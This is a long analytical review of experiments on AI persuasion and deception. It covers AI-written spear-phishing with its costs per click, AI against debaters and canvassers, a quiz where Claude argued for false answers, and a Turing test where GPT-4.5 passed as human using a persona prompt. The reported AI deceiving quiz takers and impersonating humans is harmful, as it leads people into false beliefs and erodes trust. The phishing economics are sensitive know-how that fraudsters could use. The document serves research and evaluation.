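The apparent parity in the 101-person experiment does not contradict the 14-point human lead in the other, because a lead of that size lies well inside the 101-person experiment's interval. The experiments also used different AI systems. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately, and they regard the AI's 10% as a lower bound on what stronger models could do. This is plausible, because in a small informal trial they found that ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models did.

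They also treat the human's 24% as an upper bound for more advanced models, but seven minutes of one researcher's work does not limit how good a model's email can be. Neither experiment used a model released in 2026, so the human lead at TU Braunschweig does not show that people still write more effective phishing emails than current systems.

### Cost per email and cost per click

At TU Braunschweig, the AI's emails to 4,010 people cost about $120, or $0.03 each, with roughly $20 spent on web searches and $100 on computing. The human there spent nearly 12 hours on 100 emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that computing with commercial models costs about $0.04 per email.

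Cost per click accounts for the human's higher success rate. Heiding and colleagues value a phisher's time at $34.55 an hour, the average US wage, or $2.25, their estimate of the world average. At those wages, seven minutes of work cost $4.03 or $0.26. Dividing cost by the click-through rates at TU Braunschweig gives about $17 or $1.10 per click for the human and $0.29 for the AI. Once the system is built, the AI therefore costs less per click than the human, even at the lower wage. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building it takes 260 hours, or about $16,000.

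How much the human's advantage matters depends on the attacker's aim. If the TU Braunschweig rates applied to a department of 50 people who click independently, the chance of at least one click would be over 99% with either writer, so an attacker who needs only one click would have little reason to pay a human. At the same rates, the chance that one particular executive clicks would be 24% with the human and 10% with the AI.

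Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. Their calculation assumes that the human expert spends 30 minutes on every email. But the expert email that achieved a 54% click-through rate went to 24 people, so 30 minutes of work would have come to 75 seconds per recipient, close to the one minute they assume for the AI. They reasonably reply that one broad email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, but then it would probably not get 54% from that audience either. The calculation combines the click-through rate of a shared email with the labour cost of individual ones, which overstates the human's costs for small, uniform groups and leaves the human's success rate uncertain for large ones.

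### Contests and field studies with fixed emails

In 2023, IBM compared its social engineers with ChatGPT by sending employees of a healthcare company a phishing email from each. About 14% of recipients clicked on the human-written email, compared with 11% for ChatGPT's.

Later field studies have been much larger. Czybik and colleagues summarise several in which a model wrote fixed emails without personalising them. Bethany and colleagues (2025) tested 9,129 people at a university and found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones when they appeared to come from inside the organisation. Weinz and colleagues (2025) studied 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. More than 30% of recipients clicked in some cases, particularly in smaller companies, and AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing.

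Sending an email to thousands of people gives a precise click-through rate for that email, but not for the kind of writer who produced it. Suppose the true click-through rates of emails by the same writer have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each side contributes one email, the standard error of the difference between the writers is at least √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, so the 95% interval extends at least 14 points either way, however many people receive the emails. With ten emails from each side, it would extend about 4 points either way. A three-point gap like IBM's may only mean that one side happened to write a better email. Sending more versions takes researchers little extra effort and would improve these studies more than adding another ten thousand recipients.

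### The Brigham Young University study

In September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that AI-written messages fooled people about 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. The article is based on a Brigham Young University pilot study that Francia, Taylor and colleagues (2024) first described in *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*. The study used text messages instead of emails, and nobody clicked on anything.

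Volunteers supplied details about their work, hobbies and recent social media posts. About a month later, 25 of them came to an interview and ranked 12 messages that used these details, six by GPT-4 and six by students, from most to least convincing. They also marked the point above which they thought they would be deceived. The percentages are best read as people's predictions about themselves, because volunteers who know that every message is fake may misjudge how they would respond on a busy afternoon.

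The human baseline was modest as well. Undergraduates from a cybersecurity programme or a course on deception had 15 minutes to write up to four messages each, for extra credit. Francia and colleagues strengthened this baseline by discarding incomplete and obviously weak messages. A better result for GPT-4 would show only that it outperforms briefly trained students working under time pressure.

Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages* reports a gap of 6.7 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 16.3. The interval includes zero, so the gap remains unproven. KSL reports that AI "matched or outperformed" humans in 80% of cases, but that figure counts ties in the AI's favor, so it is weak evidence of which was better.

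### What a click measures

The links in these experiments led to a harmless survey or page of advice, and the researchers did not test whether people who clicked would have gone on to enter a password. The studies therefore don't show how much harm the same clicks would cause in a real attack. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a real phishing link leads to a payoff. For their economic analysis, they used the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry. Depending on which rate they assumed, an AI phishing campaign would need 2,832 or 45,860 targets to cover its costs.

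A click also does not show that the email caused a false belief. Some people click out of curiosity or to check whether a message is genuine, and security software can open links automatically and register clicks. Someone who doesn't click may have seen through the email, ignored it, never opened it, or believed it but had no interest in what it offered.

Asking recipients for their reasons can help explain why an email worked. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, about 40% of the answers in the two AI groups mentioned personal relevance as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. The experts' email was broad but drew clicks at the same rate as the AI groups' emails, so personal detail can't have been the only reason people clicked. At TU Braunschweig, only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed the questionnaire,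 too few to learn much from.

It would be useful to measure how often recipients report the email as well as how often they click. An employee who clicks and then alerts the security team may prevent more harm than one who silently deletes the email, but the one who deletes it scores better on click-through rate.

### Why rates differ between studies

Human-written phishing emails drew clicks from about 74% of people in the earlier GPT-4 experiment, 54% in its successor and 24% at TU Braunschweig. Differences in the writers' skill probably explain only part of the variation. The first two experiments recruited volunteers, and at least those in the second expected emails based on information they had supplied. Staff at TU Braunschweig had not volunteered and had just received a warning.

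Two earlier password-reset exercises at TU Braunschweig in 2024 drew clicks from 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff. The similar email in the new study drew clicks from 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have become more alert, but also that more of them may have been on holiday or no longer using their accounts.

Spam filters can affect the result by blocking emails before anyone reads them. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails through ordinary filters, but toned down or replaced control emails that the filters blocked in testing. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their sending server from filtering. Both studies' click rates therefore describe emails that got through. An attacker would care about the click rate per email sent, which is the share of emails that pass the filter multiplied by the share of their recipients who click.

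Conventional filters may make little difference. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. A filter based on a language model could make much more difference. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious emails were, and it flagged all 51 AI-written emails from their experiment and none of 18 legitimate ones. However, 18 emails are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 10%, which would be intolerable in an office that receives thousands of emails a day.

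The control in these experiments is another phishing email rather than no persuasion at all, because people can't click on an email they never received. The AI's advantage therefore depends on how weak the control email is. Claude's emails did 4.7 times as well as the adapted spam, while the AI-personalised emails at TU Braunschweig did 1.8 times as well as generic emails that a university might use in training. The difference between those ratios reflects the control emails more than the models.

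### Can a difficulty scale make them comparable?

The US standards agency NIST developed its Phish Scale to help organisations interpret click-through rates from training exercises. A trainer counts the cues that might give an email away, such as spelling mistakes or an odd sender address, and judges how well its premise fits the recipients' work. These are combined into a difficulty rating. A click-through rate of 15% may be alarming for an email that was easy to detect but quite good for one that was hard to detect.

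The scale could help with fixed emails. If IBM's two emails had received different ratings, readers would know that the contest partly compared two premises. Personalised emails are harder to rate because the fit differs for each recipient. A good fit is also much of what a spear phisher is trying to achieve, so adjusting the AI's click-through rate for fit would remove part of the skill researchers wanted to measure. It is better to report the rating alongside the unadjusted result.

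A rating also can't correct for filters, prior warnings or volunteers who are expecting an email. Researchers could correct for some of these differences by sending the same standard email to a random group in every study, as exam boards reuse a few questions to compare candidates from different years. Researchers would have to keep replacing the standard email, since a lure that trainers use repeatedly becomes familiar and may draw fewer clicks.

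## Live text conversations against debaters and canvassers

Unlike the writer of a phishing email, a persuader in a live conversation can answer objections and try another approach. Hackenburg and colleagues studied live persuasion in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. Three were about British policy, and the fourth was the fundraising contest between Claude Opus 4.6 and the canvassers.

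### How a conversation worked

In the policy experiments, each target first rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one agreement score. There were ten policies, each stated with its drawbacks. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money and leaves the head of state unelected. Others concerned assisted suicide, the pension age and a peace deal in Ukraine.

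Software then randomly assigned the target to a persuader or to the control condition. Persuader and target alternated messages for two to ten turns, and the target could stop after the second. The median conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards the target answered the three questions again.

The control group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o. Subtracting this group's result from a persuader's removes changes unrelated to the arguments, such as people moving towards the middle of the scale when they answer a question twice.

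The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy experiments, all had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

### The human persuaders

| Group | People | Conversations | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Notice | Paid preparation | Practice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | None | None |
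| Selected laypeople | 87 | 993 | £24 | Prizes of £250–£1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days | None | 13 (3 hours) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | £30 | Same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days | 8 hours | About 5 (1.5 hours) |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 1,081 | £30 | Same prizes; about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks | 16 hours | About 25 (7 hours) |
| Professional canvassers, policy | 19 | 975 | £140 | Same prizes | 7 days | None | None |
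| Professional canvassers, donations | 18 | 1,020 | £140 | Same prizes | 7 days | None | None |

The selected laypeople were the winners of the tournament among 1,154 online workers. It ran for four elimination rounds over three weeks, with a separate pool of 2,634 targets. After each round, the workers with the highest estimated persuasive ability advanced, and they were told only that they had advanced, not how persuasive they had been. The researchers modelled this on forecasting tournaments, which have identified "superforecasters" who consistently outperform their peers.

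The debaters had competed for 8.9 years on average, and four of them were world champions. They voted on the ten policies, picking those on which they expected to be most persuasive, which favoured them over both the other humans and the AI. The canvassers in the policy experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but mostly to raise money, which differs from defending a policy such as a peace deal in Ukraine.

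### The size of the AI's lead

The AI did better than every group:

| Group | Effect relative to control (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7–9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1–7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3–7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1–6.1 |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5–5.7 |

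Selection, practice and better pay together closed just under a third of the gap between ordinary online workers and the AI. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament's winners. They were paid nearly six times as much per hour but hadn't had the winners' practice.

The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who started out opposed, at 8.7 points for targets at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Some of that difference is probably mechanical, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points, whether the persuader is an AI or a human.

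Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points in those experiments, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, especially when the person had few conversations. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

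These results are good evidence that humans as a group fell short of the AI, but they can't rule out one exceptional person. If targets' outcomes vary by 15 points after adjustment for their earlier views, a debater with 18 conversations would have to score about 6 points above the AI to be significantly better. The researchers put the chance that a new persuader from any of the groups would beat the AI below 0.1%, but that figure depends on their estimate that persuaders within a group differ very little.

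### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, review their earlier conversations with a note of how far each target had moved, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

The debaters wrote about 19% more words per message than before and made 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may not have improved at all.

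When debaters are compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points without coaching to 4.1 with it. Coaching probably accounts for about half of that fall, and a slightly lower AI score in the second experiment for the rest. The leads of 4.6 and 4.1 points in the table are not directly comparable, because the first uses the AI's average over all three policy experiments and the second uses its score in the second experiment alone.

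Eight hours gave the debaters little time to unlearn years of competitive habits, and no amount of study would have let them write as much or as quickly as the AI. In the first experiment, they wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The second experiment therefore included an AI that had to write like a debater, with replies that averaged 51 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Because models follow length limits only loosely, the researchers reset the requested length every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next day's request was

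(E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose the model has averaged 60 words per message after 40% of the conversations, and the debaters average 51. The next request is for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the model's overall average to 51 by the end. Individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models without limits (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Targets were randomly assigned to the AI with or without limits, so the limits caused this difference.

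The conditions slightly favoured the humans. The researchers had based the AI's message length on what the debaters wrote before coaching. After coaching, the debaters wrote about 61 words per message, so the AI tied with them while writing about a sixth less.

### What "better than human" means here

*Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, headlined its item on the study "AI can decisively out-persuade humans". That is a fair summary of the average results for typed conversations in which each side writes as it normally would.

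The AI won because it could say far more than coached debaters in the same 14 minutes. The experiment found no advantage in rhetorical skill, in the sense of choosing what to say in fifty words.

Even when limited to human speed and message length, the AI would probably beat most people by a wide margin. It scored about 9.7 points under those limits, tying with champion-level debaters who had prepared for weeks, while random laypeople scored 4.7. The two scores come from different experiments, so the exact gap is uncertain.

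### Does the number of facts explain the lead?

The idea that information drives AI persuasion comes from an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 language models. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), models that put more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to the person had little effect.

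In the 2026 experiments, software counted the checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues then plotted 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, by their average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) and average effect. A straight line through the points accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). When they used the number of claims to predict the outcomes of individual conversations, whether the persuader was human or AI made no clear further difference, as long as they excluded the slowed AI.

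This fits the view that the AI wins by supplying more facts, but does not prove it, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Groups that made more claims also wrote more and were often AI models with other strengths. The unrestricted AI also replied faster. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which reused the persuasion instructions from the *Science* study, found 2.9 times as many claims per message and named the newer model as the most obvious explanation. If newer models are also more persuasive for other reasons, claims and persuasiveness will rise together even if the extra claims have no effect.

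The fit also rests on only thirteen points. Among the four human groups alone, R² was again 0.89, but if there were no real relation, four points would still fit at least that closely about 6% of the time. Causation could run the other way in individual conversations, since a target who is starting to agree with an argument may ask more questions and draw out more facts.

The slowed AI fits this account poorly. The coaching figures imply that debaters made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 after it. The slowed AI made 12 and did no better than the debaters. A line from the coached debaters to the unrestricted AI, on the same logarithmic scale, would predict about 11.6 points for 12 claims, roughly 2 points more than the slowed AI achieved. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis of individual conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive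 than AI for the same number of claims, although the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0). Either debaters make up for having fewer facts in some other way, or the number of claims is a crude measure of what changes people's minds.

Targets' ratings support the same conclusion as the claim count, but not conclusively. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. But their enjoyment and sense of being understood also fell, by 6 to 7 points, and these changes could also affect persuasion.

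Experiments that randomly vary the AI's instructions provide better causal evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It was far less effective when it had to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments than under any other instructions. An AI that gave facts without being told to persuade anyone still reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Asking for short replies halved the number of words and cut the number of claims by about a third. *Just the Facts* concludes that evidence-based argument is a key driver and that none of the other explanations it tested is necessary for a large effect.

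So including facts probably matters a great deal, at least for conspiracy beliefs. It is much less certain that a thirtieth fact adds anything. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), finds the result reassuring. He argues that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of ultimately depends on what someone can reasonably claim about reality. That would follow if people could tell good evidence from claims that only sound like evidence during the conversation, but little in the data suggests they can. Some models were more accurate than the human groups and others were far less accurate, yet targets' sense of being lied to barely varied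 with accuracy. In the *Science* study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### Debates against a human opponent

Earlier comparisons used a different format, in which a model argued against a human or took a human opponent's place. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short debates with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic details about the person they were debating. With those details, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of moving someone towards its side (interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

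The paper also expresses this result as a probability. When GPT-4 and its human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (interval about 56% to 72%), which is equivalent to odds of 1.812 to 1. The human opponents were ordinary participants, so the study did not compare GPT-4 with experts.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 six-turn debates and had five people rate each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of 21 by average score. Raters thought it was clearer and more confident than the humans, but no more convincing or original, and no stronger on evidence.

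With five raters per debate, 51.2% corresponds to 256 of 500 verdicts. These are not 500 independent observations, because raters of the same debate saw the same performance. If the five usually agreed, the confidence interval would be close to the one for 100 verdicts, about 41% to 61%, a range compatible with a clear advantage for either side. The ranking is also uncertain, because each human took part in only about five debates.

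Newer models are probably better than Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, but the tasks differ too much to measure two years of progress by comparing this tie with the later clear win. In the debates, onlookers chose a winner, and a skilled opponent could challenge whatever the model said. In the policy conversations, only the persuader and the target took part. Making many claims may work much less well when someone who has prepared for weeks can point out the weakest one.

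### Asking for money

The donation experiment tested whether Claude's lead extends from opinions to actions. This was uncertain because earlier work by some of the same researchers had found information-heavy conversations less effective at getting people to take political action. The researchers therefore told Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. In the revised paper, the effects were 21.3 points for Claude and 6.6 for the canvassers. The June 2026 version gave 17.2 and 6.4, the figures used in commentary from that summer.

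Most of Claude's 14.7-point lead came from larger gifts. Its extra donors made up 6.0% of targets, so even if each had given the whole pound, they would have added only 6 pence per person. At least 8.7 pence therefore came from people giving more than they would have given a canvasser. Claude's lead was smaller in the share of people who donated, which is a closer parallel to fraud than the average gift because a victim who hands over a password or a bank code has complied completely.

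The experiment provides little evidence about how Claude persuaded people to donate. Targets rated their partner on 14 statements covering seven ways of encouraging donations, such as helping someone plan how to give or appealing to their identity. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14, though its instructions covered only one of the seven ways. Claude may have used all seven well, or targets may have rated everything about the conversation more highly because they liked it or had just given away most of their bonus.

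In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that "nearly 3x" overstates the result because people were giving away fractions of a pound. The objection is fair because, although the money was real, the targets had only just received it and would have gained little by keeping it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves list large or recurring donations among the outcomes for which results may differ.

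### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the targets back. The median time since the conversations was 10 months for the first two policy experiments and five months for the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. Human persuaders' effects had also largely faded. Targets from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after a median of four and a half months, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

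The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who answer an invitation months later may differ from those who ignore it. Still, earlier work gives reason to expect a large decline. David Rand, an author of several AI persuasion studies, told AFP that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). If an effect of 12.9 points kept halving every month, only 0.4 points would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. The 1.9 points therefore suggest that the decline slows and leaves a small lasting change, though the experiments differ too much to be sure.

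Some changes in belief may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted for at least two months.

Fading matters most when the persuader needs the target to act later. A campaign that talks to voters in spring would have little effect left by autumn, while one that reaches them the day before the election would keep almost all of its effect. A fraudster needs the effect to last only until the payment goes through.

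### Strangers, paid volunteers and typed text

All the human persuaders were strangers to their targets. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A colleague or local councillor, for example, starts with credibility that the canvassers in the experiment lacked.

The targets had agreed to take part in a study and received about £12 an hour. Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, which is what limits AI's influence. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, a useful but modest saving. Linch goes further and guesses that AI persuasion, broadly defined, is still between the level of the median person and that of the median professional,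 mainly because its visible effects on the world are so small. His definition includes building relationships and founding ideologies, which a 14-minute chat does not test, so his guess is compatible with the experimental results. It also rests on an overall impression of the world, and successful covert persuasion would leave few visible traces.

Targets also did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people the AI is trying to persuade them does reduce persuasion. *Just the Facts* detected no such reduction, but its interval does not rule out a loss of about 6 points, roughly half the effect. A rule requiring disclosure of persuasive intent could therefore reduce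 the AI's lead, if persuaders obeyed it.

The restriction to text may matter most, because the AI's lead may have come mainly from the amount of information it gave. If so, much of that lead should disappear in speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at around 150, so a human could say more than four times as much on the telephone. An AI would need about two minutes to read out one of its 294-word replies and would have to let the other person interrupt. Voice also changes rapport and trust, which could help either side. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), AI persuaders changed the views of 24 people in spoken conversations significantly more than a control dialogue did. That experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether a canvasser on the telephone would have done better.

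## Experiments in which success means a false belief

A canvasser who raises money, or a debater who persuades someone to support the monarchy, may have told the truth throughout. To measure deception, experimenters can choose a task with a known right answer and ask the persuader to argue for a wrong one. The persuader succeeds only if the target comes to believe something false, and nobody has to judge which sentences in the transcript were misleading.

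When a question has a known answer, researchers can also tell whether the target was left worse off. A target who changes her mind about the pension age may have had good reason to, but one who concludes that Darwin did not sail on the Beagle is wrong.

### A quiz with an adviser who may be lying

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, success means a false belief. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experiment. The later version has a more cautious title and adds a follow-up on a second model.

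The researchers recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders. Of the 888 quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions. Some were true-or-false trivia, some offered an invented wrong answer, such as a civilisation that never existed, and the rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The pair had up to three minutes and had to write at least two messages each. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

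Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. Bonuses of £10 each went to the 50 most successful persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a partner, and the 25 most accurate who worked alone.

| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
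| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

The accuracy figures are the better measure of deception because Claude's targets would have gotten some answers wrong without its influence. People who worked alone got 29.8% wrong. Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points and the human persuaders lowered it by 7.8, so Claude caused about twice as many errors. The difference of 7.3 points has an interval of roughly 2.9 to 11.7.

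Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when misleading them and raised it by 12.2 points when informing them, but accuracy could rise by only about 30 points and fall by about 70. Relative to those limits, Claude corrected about 41% of errors (12.2 ÷ 29.8) and turned about 22% of right answers into wrong ones (15.1 ÷ 70.2). By that measure, Claude was better at informing people than at misleading them, unlike in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, perhaps because many quiz takers already half knew the answers.

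Claude's lead over humans is also more robust when the goal is to persuade people of wrong answers than of right ones. When the researchers dropped 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, the lead on right answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The lead on wrong answers was still 9.7 points.

The forecasts fit the design badly because they had no right answer at the time of the quiz. The researchers gave persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks and counted that as the truth. Events followed the trend on only 14 of the 18 questions, so on the other four a "deceived" quiz taker ended up with a correct prediction. The result doesn't depend on these questions, since Claude's lead in causing wrong answers grows from 10.3 to 11.8 points without them.

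### Targets grew more resistant

On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human persuader. That lead shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from Claude's false claims. Acceptance of those fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while the change for true claims was too small to distinguish from zero. Acceptance of human persuaders' claims held steady, whether the claims were true or false.

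Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust Claude after catching it in a lie. When a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, later compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, the same experience made almost no difference (59.1% versus 60.0%).

This analysis was exploratory, and people who know one answer probably know others, so they might have complied less anyway. But then they should have complied less with human persuaders too. Participants may also have tired of Claude's style. When the researchers had a newer Claude model count repetitive turns of phrase and argument, it found 5.3 kinds per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for humans.

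A ten-question average therefore mixes two situations. The result on the first question would matter most for a fraudster who needs only one lie believed, while a fraudster who has to keep lying to the same person would face the growing resistance.

The follow-up experiment tested the model DeepSeek v3 on 374 people, with another 185 working alone. Questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. When DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, it lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 15.1 for Claude. The larger drop probably reflects the new questions, because on the question types that both experiments used, people accepted 34.7% of DeepSeek's false answers and 40.0% of Claude's, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Compared with the human results taken from the original experiment, DeepSeek led by 6.5 points on wrong answers and had no clear lead on right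 ones.

### How good a baseline are paid online workers?

The human persuaders were "incentivized", but with 50 bonuses for 354 people, the average persuader could expect only £1.41. Winning a bonus also depended heavily on luck, because each persuader had only one target and the number of lies they had to tell was random. At the average success rates, someone who had to argue for seven right answers and three wrong ones would succeed about seven times, while an equally skilled persuader with three right answers and seven wrong ones would succeed about five times.

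The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Typing speed explains some of that gap, but 14 words in two or three minutes doesn't suggest great effort. The persuaders also had no training and no record of success at this kind of task. Because 354 different people each met one target, a few unusually good or bad liars can't have decided the result. The experiment gives a solid estimate of how well ordinary online workers deceive strangers for a small prize, but little evidence about how well experts would.

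In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over elite debaters was a little over half its lead over random online workers. If Claude's 10.3-point lead on wrong answers in the quiz shrank in the same proportion against experts, it would be about 6 points. This estimate is little better than a guess, because debaters practise arguing rather than lying, and people who lie for a living might close the gap entirely.

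The quiz result also may not carry over to other tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and humans across earlier studies. The choice of model, the topic and whether the persuader could reply explained much of the wide variation in results.

### Lying about being human

Claude misled people about trivia without hiding that it was an AI. Afterwards, 91% of the quiz takers who talked to it correctly said their partner was an AI. Among those who had a human partner and gave an answer, 51% also thought their partner was an AI. So the comparison was not really blind, although people who mistook a human for an AI complied about as often as those who didn't.

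Many frauds depend on a false identity, and the Turing test measures whether a machine can adopt the simplest one, that of a human. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way to ask whether machines can think. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) also treats it as a direct measure of deception, because a model succeeds by making someone believe it is a person.

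In their version, an interrogator chats by text with two "witnesses" at once, one human and one AI, on a split screen. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. After five minutes, the interrogator decides which one is human. A model's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judges it to be the human.

The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 Prolific workers, who played 1,023 games. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 405B, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check on effort, because interrogators who couldn't spot it probably weren't trying.

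All the language models had instructions to pass as human. Some also had a persona instruction, which described a particular kind of person to imitate.

| AI witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
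| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, then measured its effect on new participants, so luck in choosing it shouldn't have inflated the result.

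Humans still did part of the work of deception. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. This matters little for fraud, where a criminal can write the persona, but it matters more for predicting whether a model would deceive people well on its own initiative.

### What a pass means

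Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, so a model can pass because the sample is too small to detect a shortfall. LLaMa with the persona passed among students at 45%, but with 108 games the confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%, so students may have been able to identify the human nearly two times in three. The researchers recognise this problem, so they included ELIZA and also tested whether models scored above 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly did in both groups.

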